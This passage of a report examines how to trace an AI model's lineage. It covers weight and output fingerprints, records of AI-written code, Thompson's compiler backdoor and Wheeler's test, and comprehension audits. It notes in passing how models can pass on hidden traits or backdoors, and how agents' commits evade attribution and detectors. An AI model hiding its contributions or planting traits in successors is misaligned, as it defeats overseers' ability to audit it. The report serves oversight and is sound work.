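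Many fingerprints also fail against someone determined to remove them. Zhang and colleagues report this weakness in earlier methods, and Hu and colleagues found it in their own when the opponent fully understood the method. Finding a match is therefore more informative than finding none.

### Searching a large repository

Even a match is weak evidence when it comes from searching a very large number of models. Related models make up a large proportion of the benchmarks, about half in Cisco's, but almost none of the models in a public repository descend from any particular parent.

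Suppose M turns out to be flawed and an investigator compares it with all two million models on Hugging Face. Assume that 2,000 of them really descend from M and that the test detects 95% of these, or 1,900. The number of false matches depends on the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly matches:

| False-positive rate | False matches | Share of all matches that are correct |
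|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (1 in 56) | About 35,700 | 5% |
| 1% | About 20,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 2,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 200 | 90% |

If a test had a 1% false-positive rate, more than nine in ten of the models it flagged would be false positives. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 9,500. To show with 95% confidence that a test achieved that rate, researchers would need to run it on about 28,000 independent pairs of unrelated models without an error.

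No test in the comparison comes close to that. If TrFP's 672 unrelated pairs were independent, they would be enough to show that its false-positive rate is below about 0.45%. But they all come from the same seven families, which can be paired in only 21 ways, and 21 successes in a row would be consistent with an error rate as high as 13%. The real uncertainty probably lies between these figures. The same caution applies to LLMPrint, because the hundreds of variants used to test it come from only five base models.

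Searching in the other direction, from B to its possible parents, is easier because there are fewer models to check. But if the error rate is 1 in 56 and errors are independent, a model unrelated to all 150 entries in Cisco's database would match two or three of them by chance, on average. The true parent would probably rank first if it were in the database. The risk of naming the wrong parent is greater when the true one is missing, because the best remaining candidate may look convincing.

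A second test on the matches would help. If two tests each wrongly match 1% of unrelated models and their errors are independent, both will wrongly match only 0.01%. But the errors may well not be independent, since two models trained on similar data can match on several tests. An investigator should combine tests that examine different things, such as answers and weights, and also use ordinary evidence such as release dates, since a model that came out before M can't descend from it.

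How many false matches are tolerable depends on how the matches are used. If each match only leads to a safety test for the flaw found in M, a 1% false-positive rate is useful, because it cuts the number of models to test from two million to about 22,000. The same rate would be unacceptable if a match were the sole basis for a lawsuit or for withdrawing a product.

### Teachers, code and choices

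Weight tests are much less useful for detecting distillation, although distillation can pass traits from teacher to student. TechRepublic's *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security* reports that Cisco's definition of lineage covers distillation as well as fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging. But a student can start from any base model and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. In that case, a weight test detects the student's base model rather than its teacher.

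Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on three models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made by distilling its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models. SELF matched each one to its Qwen or Llama base, with distances of 3.4 to 4.8. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that SELF works on distilled models. The matches show that distillation leaves the base model's fingerprint intact, but they don't show that SELF can identify R1 as the teacher.

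Refusal vectors gave a similar but weaker result. Xu and Sheng found that the distilled Llama model had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 with four other Llama derivatives, compared with 0.69 to 0.95 among those four. They attribute the lower similarity to distillation, which transfers knowledge without preserving the original parameters.

A teacher might be easier to detect from a student's answers, since distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher's answers. Small experiments have found statistical traces of teachers in their students, but the main benchmark for the black-box test can't be used to measure how well the test detects teachers. The benchmark lists DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, among its pre-trained models, so naming GPT-2 as DistilGPT2's parent would count as an error.

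Comparing the weights of A and B could not settle whether A wrote B's training data. If A and M share a base model, the test would match A with B whether or not A wrote the data, because B inherited the shared weights through M. If A and M have different base models, the test would probably find no match even if A wrote every example.

Comparing A with M would be more useful, because B's testers need to know whether the two share a base model. SELF or the second stage of Cisco's kit could help if the weights of both models are available. If A is available only over the internet, a tester could build an LLMPrint fingerprint from M or M's suspected base. However, Hu and colleagues tested the method on descendants of a known model, not on two models with a common ancestor.

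Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* lists many things a model can inherit from other organisations' models, including base weights, distillation teachers, synthetic training data and reward signals. It aims mostly to detect inherited base weights, in particular the Qwen weights from which NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models.

No test of this kind reveals a code parent or a selection parent, because the weights are the same whoever wrote the training script or picked the checkpoint. In the worked example, tests on the finished model reliably reveal only M's contribution out of the four made to B. An investigator has to examine the training script itself to find out whether A wrote it.

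## Can code be traced to the model that wrote it?

A company can usually trace code to a model only if its coding tools recorded the model's contribution when the code was written. Software that tries to recognise AI-written code afterwards makes too many mistakes to replace a record, and it rarely identifies the particular model. In the worked example, somebody has to show that model A wrote the script that trained model B.

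### What version control records

Developers keep code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores a project's history as a series of *commits*. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message, a date and an author's name, and Git identifies it by a hash. The command *git blame* shows which commit last changed each line of a file and who is listed as that commit's author. Git takes the author's name from the settings of the computer or account and does not check who or what wrote the line. If model A runs on a developer's laptop and commits the training script, Git will normally list the developer as the author.

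"Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE" (2026) describes a project in which agents helped translate a proof from quantum complexity theory into a form that a computer can check. Early agent sessions used the host computer's Git credentials and left nothing to identify their commits as the work of agents. The team set up separate agent accounts only later. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 464 came from those accounts and another 324 named an agent as co-author, for a total of 788 (28.4%). The history doesn't show how many of the other commits also came from agents.

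A co-author's name goes in a *trailer*, a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" at the end of the commit message. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that users can change Claude Code's settings to replace its trailer with any text, and Cursor's to turn its trailer off. Developers who mention AI are often vague about what it did. Of the 14,300 commits examined in *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), 95% referred to AI tools, but only 29.5% clearly credited AI with generating the code or assisting.

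The Linux kernel project's rule on disclosing AI use didn't work. Its documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the AI tool and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing both with "LLM", arguing that the names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The change would have removed the information that matters most for lineage. Corbet (2026), who circulated the proposal, mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers.

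In October, the Linux kernel's senior developers agreed to stop requiring contributors to disclose AI use. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, carried the disclosure trailer, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. A developer on the kernel mailing list had argued that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors can deny using AI, and that it penalised honest ones. By mid-October the patch removing the rule had wide support but, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, was not yet part of the kernel.

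### The Agent Trace format

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording which lines of a file came from an AI system. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents. The format's basic unit is the *trace record*, which a coding tool writes when it changes files. A record for B's training script might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c9e6679-7425-40de-944b-e07fc1f90ae7",
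  "timestamp": "2026-05-04T09:30:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3f7a2b1c9d0e4f5a6b7c8d9e0f1a2b3c4d5e6f70"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "train.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:example:session-17",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "example-lab/model-a-20260301"
      },
      "ranges": [
        { "start_line": 1, "end_line": 80,
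          "content_hash": "murmur3:5d1c07be" },
        { "start_line": 81, "end_line": 84,
          "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } }
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

According to this record, A wrote lines 1 to 80 of the script in session 17, and lines 81 to 84 combine its work with a person's. The format has four contributor types: *human*, *ai*, *mixed* (AI output that a person edited, or the reverse) and *unknown*. The type given for a conversation applies to all its line ranges unless a range has its own.

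To find out who wrote a line, a reader runs git blame to get the commit that last changed it, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. Line numbers refer to the file as it was at that commit. The content hash helps find the same lines after somebody has moved them. Cursor's examples use MurmurHash3, a fast hash function that, unlike those used in signed records, doesn't resist deliberate forgery.

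The link to the conversation may be the most valuable field for tracing lineage, because it can lead to the prompts that A received. The link works only while the tool's maker keeps the conversation and lets investigators read it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) describes linking to conversations instead of storing them as an advantage, because it keeps personal and other sensitive information out of the records.

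Most of these fields are optional. A record that marks lines 1 to 80 as AI-written is valid even if it doesn't identify a model, a commit or a conversation. If the tool names a model, it uses the provider's name for it, which can include a release date but isn't a hash of the weights.

Cursor deliberately left legal ownership, code quality, and the training data that influenced the code out of the format, so a record can identify A as a code parent but not A's own ancestors. Cursor also chose not to specify where tools should store records or what they should do when developers rewrite a project's history.

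Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced its support for the Agent Trace format in January 2026 and listed Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the other supporters. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams using coding agents to assess tools built on the format, and saw early signs of adoption. But Agent Trace is still at version 0.1.0 and is labelled a request for comments. Under its own rules, records that give "0.1.0" as the version number are invalid, although Cursor's examples use it. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* described tools that write the records but found no established equivalent of git blame for reading them.

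### Trailers, notes and signed records

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that now belongs to OpenAI, already keeps line-by-line records of AI-written code. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, the extension compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. When somebody commits the changes, the extension attaches a note listing the lines written in each session, along with that session's agent, model and responsible person.

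| Method | Detail | Protection against later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Whole commit; may name the model | The commit's hash covers the trailer |
| Git AI note | Lines, session and model | The commit's hash does not cover the note |
| Agent Trace record | Lines; model and conversation optional | No signature field; depends on where the tool stores it |
| Signed trace record | Same as the record inside | The signature exposes any change |

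Trailers are crude but hard to alter unnoticed, because editing one changes the commit's hash. Someone can edit a Git AI note without changing the hash. A tool could make such edits detectable by signing every record it writes, for instance by placing an Agent Trace record inside an in-toto statement.

Such a record would still be only as reliable as its signer. A company that runs A on its own servers knows which model answered each request, so its signature would be better evidence that A produced certain lines than a developer's would be. But the company's signature couldn't show that those lines ended up in the script unchanged.

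### Edits, rewritten history and silent tools

Suppose A writes a line that sets the learning rate to 0.0001, and a person changes the value to 0.001. Git blame and Git AI both now attribute the line to the person, although A wrote everything in it except the number. An Agent Trace tool could mark the line as mixed, but that label doesn't show who chose the number, the part that affects training. An investigator would have to compare the two versions of the line. Such edits are common. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of *pull requests* (proposals to add a set of commits to a project) written with Claude Code, in which 45.1% of those accepted had been changed further.

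Developers often rewrite a project's history by *rebasing* commits, which recreates them on top of a newer version of the project, or by *squashing* several into one. The resulting commits have new hashes, so a record that refers to an old hash no longer leads to the current code. A trailer survives a rebase because Git copies the commit message, but after a squash it may disappear or apply to the whole combined commit.

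Git AI tries to copy its notes to the new commits within a fraction of a second. It lists a few Git commands that it doesn't handle, and its release notes say that before a recent fix, squashed and rebased commits sometimes lost their notes or credited the wrong author. Jujutsu, a newer version control system, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. But kleptog (2026), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, points out in *git rebase / history rewrite* that standard Git strips out this identifier when a colleague rebases the work.

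Sometimes there is no report to preserve. A person can copy A's code from a chat window into the editor, where it probably looks as if the person typed it. A can also write a small program that writes the training script. Cursor still counts code produced this way as the agent's, and suggests comparing the files before and after the program runs, but leaves this to each tool.

A line of code with no record should therefore count as unknown, not as human. Researchers don't always make this distinction. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found 48,563 agent commits by searching for agents' names, and labelled all other commits "non-agent". Horikawa and colleagues report that in a widely used dataset, 5% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained an explicit sign of an agent.

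### Recognising AI-written code without records

Horikawa and colleagues ran the most realistic test of detection so far. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, including commits that five coding agents had signed, and removed the signatures. They then trained detectors on some projects and tested them on others.

The best detectors scored 0.859 on AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen agent commit as more agent-like than a randomly chosen human one; guessing scores 0.5. But only 5.9% of the test commits came from agents. In 100,000 such commits, the most precise detector would find about 2,900 of the 5,900 agent commits and wrongly flag about 5,900 human ones, so only a third of its flags would be correct. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the commits labeled human were probably written by agents that left no signature.

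Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes. The median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same projects. A detector that used only the code scored 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, a detector that used both message and code scored only 0.600 for Claude Code. Telling an agent to write short messages would presumably remove much of the evidence.

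Detectors also did worse on agents absent from their training data. On Claude Code, the score of a detector based on features such as message length fell to 0.702, and the score of one based on vocabulary fell to 0.524, which is close to guessing. This matters for B because a company's internal model A may never have appeared in any detector's training data.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on isolated pieces of code from 77 models in 11 families. It scored them by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the categories. A perfect score is 1. Trained detectors averaged 0.63 at telling AI code from human code on the kind of programs they had trained on, and about 0.20 on other kinds, such as research code. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test. These averages include weak detectors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.62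 on a sample without special training. *Droid* (2025), an earlier project that shares much of the same data, had reported that detectors carried over between related languages and between kinds of program, so the results depend heavily on how different the test code is from the training code.

Identifying which model wrote the code is harder still. The detector that was best at identifying a model's family recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's models but only 7% of the code from DeepSeek's, and it labelled 48% of the code from the StarCoder models as human-written. None of these tests covered telling versions of the same model apart, which is necessary for a lineage record. When a model had rewritten or completed a person's code, the best detector labelled 58% of the results as entirely AI-written and only 39% correctly.

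For B, a detector could help an investigator decide which files to look at first. It couldn't establish that A wrote the training script.

### Thompson's argument against trusting source code

B's training might not have run as written, even if there were a complete record of who wrote the script and a careful reading found nothing wrong with it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

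People write programs as source code, and a *compiler* translates it into instructions for the processor. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually translate its source code with an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson described an attack that exploits this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
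2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source code.

Every source file is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password to the login program. If a developer recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the installed version inserts both changes into the new compiler. Reading source code can't reveal the attack, because it exists only in compiled code.

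A training script depends on a lot of compiled software, including the Python interpreter, the numerical libraries and the programs that run on the graphics processors. Any of these could alter B's training without leaving a trace in the script. Subliminal learning resembles Thompson's attack in that a model can pass a trait to its successor through data in which nobody can find it. But that transfer is partial and unreliable, while Thompson's compiler copies its changes exactly.

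### Wheeler's reply and reproducible builds

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a way to detect Thompson's attack and called it *diverse double-compiling*. He demonstrated it in 2005 on a small C compiler, and in his 2009 doctoral dissertation on the much larger GCC. It requires a second compiler, T, from a different source. Let K be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and c(s, X) the program that results when compiler X compiles s. The tester checks that K reproduces itself, so that c(s, K) = K, and then computes

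S₁ = c(s, T)

S₂ = c(s, S₁)

and compares S₂ with K, bit by bit.

S₁ and K will contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of s, they behave the same way, so they must give the same output when they compile s. S₁ outputs S₂ and K outputs a copy of itself, so S₂ and K must match. If K contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, S₂ will be clean and won't match K. T can be slow or have other faults, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection.

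The comparison works only if compiling the same source in the same way always gives the same file. Many programs fail this condition because the build process inserts the date or a folder name, or adds files in a varying order. Developers who make *reproducible builds* remove these differences so that anybody with the same source and tools can produce an identical file and compare hashes. This exposes secret changes made to a program on a build server. Reproducible builds alone don't detect Thompson's attack, because people who use the same corrupted compiler will all get the same corrupted file.

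### How far these methods carry over to training

Reproducible builds and Wheeler's test carry over well to the ordinary software in a training pipeline. A company could require reproducible builds of the interpreter and libraries used to train B, and could apply Wheeler's test to the compilers.

Wheeler's test fits training much less well. The closest equivalent would be to retrain B with different libraries on another manufacturer's processors. The tester could expect only an approximate match, as in proof-of-learning, so a backdoor with a small enough effect on the weights could go undetected within the tolerance. An exact repeat may be possible on the original hardware and software, but it would also reproduce any attack hidden in them. Wheeler's test needs an exact match from independent tools, which training doesn't currently offer.

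The methods hardly apply to A's own work. A compiler's source code determines what the compiler should do, but many different scripts could satisfy a prompt asking for a training script. An unrelated model given the same prompt would almost certainly write a different script from A's, and the difference would not be evidence about A's honesty. The company could train a second model with the unrelated model's script and data and look for differences in behaviour, but it would then have to work out which ones mattered.

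Where Wheeler's test applies, a match shows only that a program corresponds to its source code. If A put a harmful instruction in plain view in the training script, every compiler would translate it faithfully, and only a reader who understood the script would catch it.

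## Do audits of AI-written code show that people understand it?

Most audits of AI-written code don't test whether anyone understands it. An auditor can examine the code, the review process, or what the people responsible for the code know about it. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other two. In the worked example, a security scanner might find no faults in model A's training script, and the company's records might correctly show that an engineer approved it, even if the engineer never read it.

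Auditors already check whether AI developers have suitable procedures, using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't cover what staff understand. Regulators test what nuclear reactor operators and pilots know, and Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar examination, a *comprehension audit*, for people who build AI systems. They base this proposal partly on evidence that people are reviewing code less thoroughly.

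### Human review as the volume of code grows

In many software projects, a colleague reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before anyone merges it into the main code. Reviewers look for defects, and they also learn what the change does. A decline in review therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that people understand less of the code.

Bodkin and colleagues measured review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with October 2025 to June 2026. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median output of 337 regular contributors rose from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines of code a quarter. By the end, 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI use.

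| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a human, early 2024 | Reviewed by a human, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. Their review rate fell the most, but much of that fall came from repositories that became active later. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, their review rate was still 44% in June 2026. The gap between pull requests with and without detected AI use disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests.

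The fall in comments per line is the main evidence that reviewers are paying less attention, but part of it comes from larger pull requests. The published totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 to 600 changed lines, while the average number of comments on it fell from 1.45 to 1.10. The growth in size therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the decline in comments per line. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to discuss.

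He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found a sharper change at a single mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

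The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Review by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests a month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They add that a merge rate is poor evidence of quality once review becomes more lenient.

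### Where the two studies disagree

Reviewers in the open-source projects kept looking at about the same share of ordinary pull requests but wrote less per line. At the company, many changes stopped getting human review. The studies also seem to conflict on AI-written changes. These drew fewer comments per line in the open-source projects but about 9% more comments per pull request at the company, after adjustment for author, month and size. Much of this conflict arises because the studies use different units. In the open-source data for June 2026, reviewed pull requests with and without detected AI use had nearly the same number of comments, about 1.1 each, but those with AI use were longer, so they had fewer comments per line.

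The more important disagreement is over whether thinner review does harm. Bodkin and colleagues treat it as a safety risk but have no data on defects. He and colleagues have some, and see no sudden drop in quality. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so reverts could stay flat even as quality fell if fewer people understood the code well enough to notice. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Customers also tend to complain when a support platform breaks, whereas a subtle flaw in B's training script might produce no complaints for a long time.

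Neither study covers the private code of the largest AI developers, for which the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking outputs for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from *oversight capacity*, the expertise, staff time and tools available, because a company can have the capacity and not use it.

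Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work to check, and people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. But agents also free staff time for checking, leave detailed logs and can do some of the checking themselves. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the need for oversight clearly grew, and human oversight per change clearly shrank. Whether the gap grew depends on how good the automated reviewers were, which the study did not measure.

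Chan and colleagues propose to measure the gap more directly with *oversight effectiveness retrospectives*. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, it records the kind of human review and how much AI helped with that review. It then tracks defects and calculates the share of items that have them and the time to discovery, broken down by severity and level of review. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work has come to need more oversight.

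These retrospectives need reliable labels for AI-written code, which many projects lack. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such retrospectives as low to moderate, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Existing checks may also catch human errors more readily than AI errors. Reviewers probably read risky changes more closely, so carefully reviewed work could show more defects than work that nobody read. A company could correct for this by randomly assigning some changes to closer review.

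Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures lag behind the problem and have no obvious threshold at which a company should stop. They want to test understanding before the defects appear.

### How AI use affects what developers learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on whether AI help affects understanding. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Without using AI, everyone then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. People need these skills to check code they did not write.

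The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The difference was largest on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some participants spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their scores strongly. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from the screen recordings. Average scores were 24 to 39% in the three patterns where participants left most of the thinking to the assistant, and 65 to 86% in the three where they stayed mentally engaged. The highest average came from people who had the assistant generate code and then worked to understand it. But participants chose their own way of working, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

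Other trials support the idea that how people use an assistant matters, though their average effects differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which improvement was correlated with independent effort but not with how often people asked for help.

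These experiments measured learning over minutes or days, and none tested experienced researchers who supervise agents for months. Still, the results imply that an auditor can't use the share of code that AI wrote to judge what an engineer understands. Two engineers who each let A write their training script could differ widely in how well they understand it, and the auditor would have to question them to find out.

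### How a comprehension audit works

The unit of a comprehension audit is a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe, a dataset or a completed experiment. It may consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for outside experts with long-term access to the company, though an internal team could also run it.

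1. **Selection.** The auditors follow the company's work and choose contributions within a fixed budget. They can pick important or novel work, follow up warning signs such as falling review comments, or choose at random. They may drop a contribution that looks low-risk and publish their reasons, but not one from the required random sample.
2. **Preparation.** They study the code, design, results and decision records without telling the people responsible.
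3. **Notice.** The company chooses who will attend, and the auditors can require others who played a material part. The meeting must take place too soon for anyone to make up for missing knowledge. If it doesn't, the contribution goes on hold until it does.
4. **Oral examination.** For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what they made, why they made it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. The auditors look for what people understood when they approved the work.
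5. **Grading.** The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer, but nobody has to know everything. One critical gap is enough for a failure, while gaps in less critical areas can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing them.
6. **Pause.** After a failure, the company stops releasing anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release and must withdraw affected releases.
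7. **Appeal.** The contributors can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal does not give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

The audit is not meant to punish individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues want failures kept out of performance reviews. Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with their results. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows.

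An auditor examining B could therefore ask why the company used a dataset that A wrote, or how A ranked the checkpoints, and would not accept "A handled it" as an answer. But the team could pass the audit without knowing whether A's number sequences carried a hidden trait into B, because nobody can yet tell that from the data.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they generated with Claude Fable and then edited. In one, a team has built software that tries fine-tuning settings, scores the resulting checkpoints and automatically promotes the best to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. Every pull request was reviewed, and all the automated tests passed. The team lead explains the design well and says that the software leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague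 finds that the software instead ranks unfinished runs, filling in any missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first partly because of a safety score that was never measured. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

The software in this story does the same job A did for B when A picked the checkpoint. A review of the process would have found nothing wrong, and the fault emerged only when someone asked a follow-up question.

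In the other case, an engineer reran a benchmark after an odd result and reported only the second run. The engineer can describe the anomaly and its possible causes but can't justify leaving out the first run. The team passes, because Bodkin and colleagues separate errors of judgement from failures of understanding. This keeps the grade focused on understanding, but the audited document was an evaluation report for a model about to be released, and a company would be wrong to read the pass as an endorsement of that report.

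### How many audits are enough

Because each audit is slow, the auditors can examine only a sample. Let p be the share of contributions that would fail. As with Shavit's chip inspections, n independent audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this at least D, the auditors need

n ≥ ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 ≈ 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so the answer is 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

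| Failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula treats the audits as independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. This holds approximately if the auditors draw contributions at random from the whole of a large company. It breaks down if they take several from the same team, because people who work together tend to share habits. Suppose a company has 20 equally productive teams, and five of them, a quarter, understand none of their work while the rest understand all of it. If the auditors save time by taking all 17 contributions from four randomly chosen teams, the chance that they include a failing team is

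1 − C(15, 4) / C(20, 4) ≈ 0.72

instead of 0.99. Spreading the same 17 audits over 17 teams would make detection certain in this example, since only three teams would escape. The auditors have a reason to concentrate on a few teams, however, because learning a team's systems takes weeks.

The table's figures also hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of failures, the chance that an audit finds one falls from 25% to 15%, and they need 29 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one. If all the auditors lack the same expertise, extra audits may not help, because they will all miss the same kind of gap.

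Even if all 17 randomly chosen contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Random sampling is also a poor way to check any one system. If a company produced 2,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits would have less than a 1% chance of including B's training script. Finding out whether people understood B therefore requires an audit of B specifically.

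### Cost, rehearsed answers and lack of testing

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. It would require roughly 1,000 hours from the auditors, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours from the company, not counting onboarding and setting up access. At the same pace, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would occupy about eight auditors for a quarter. The auditors would all need expertise comparable to that of the people they examine, and few people with that expertise are available.

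Many organisations spend little time checking AI-written code. ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety* reports a survey by the software company Cloudsmith in which 31% of respondents spent ten hours a month or less validating, auditing or securing AI-written code. One in twenty did not audit it at all.

The estimate also leaves out the time staff would spend understanding AI-written work well enough to pass an audit, which is probably the largest burden. At a company where most changes now go through with no written human comment, that time could cancel much of the gain from using AI. Bodkin and colleagues would presumably reply that the audit is meant to slow work to the speed at which staff can understand it. A company racing its competitors may disagree, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that competitive pressure could weaken the audits over time.

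Contributors could also study hard for the meeting or memorise answers that an AI system wrote. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder, as the story of the unfinished runs illustrates. Someone who studies successfully does come to understand the audited work, which has some value. But contributions that the auditors did not choose would get no such attention, so the sample would make the whole company look better informed than it is.

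A more serious weakness is that no one has shown that comprehension audits work. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature and set targets for the pilot, such as 90% agreement between two auditors who grade separately. Agreement would show that the rules are clear but not that the grades are correct. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found few gaps, they could not tell whether staff understood the code well or the audit had failed to detect what they didn't understand.

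A pilot could test this by including some contributions whose presenters had deliberately not read the code, without telling the auditors which. A company could also combine the audits with the retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose, to check whether contributions that passed had fewer defects. Without such evidence, a pass shows only that people could answer the auditors' questions, and its value for safety is an assumption.

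### Automated review as a substitute

The company that He and colleagues studied has already moved a long way towards automated review. The study compares how many pull requests each kind of review covered, not how many defects each found. It therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers find more defects than people do, a result that might make requiring people to understand the code look like the wrong goal. He and colleagues also note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

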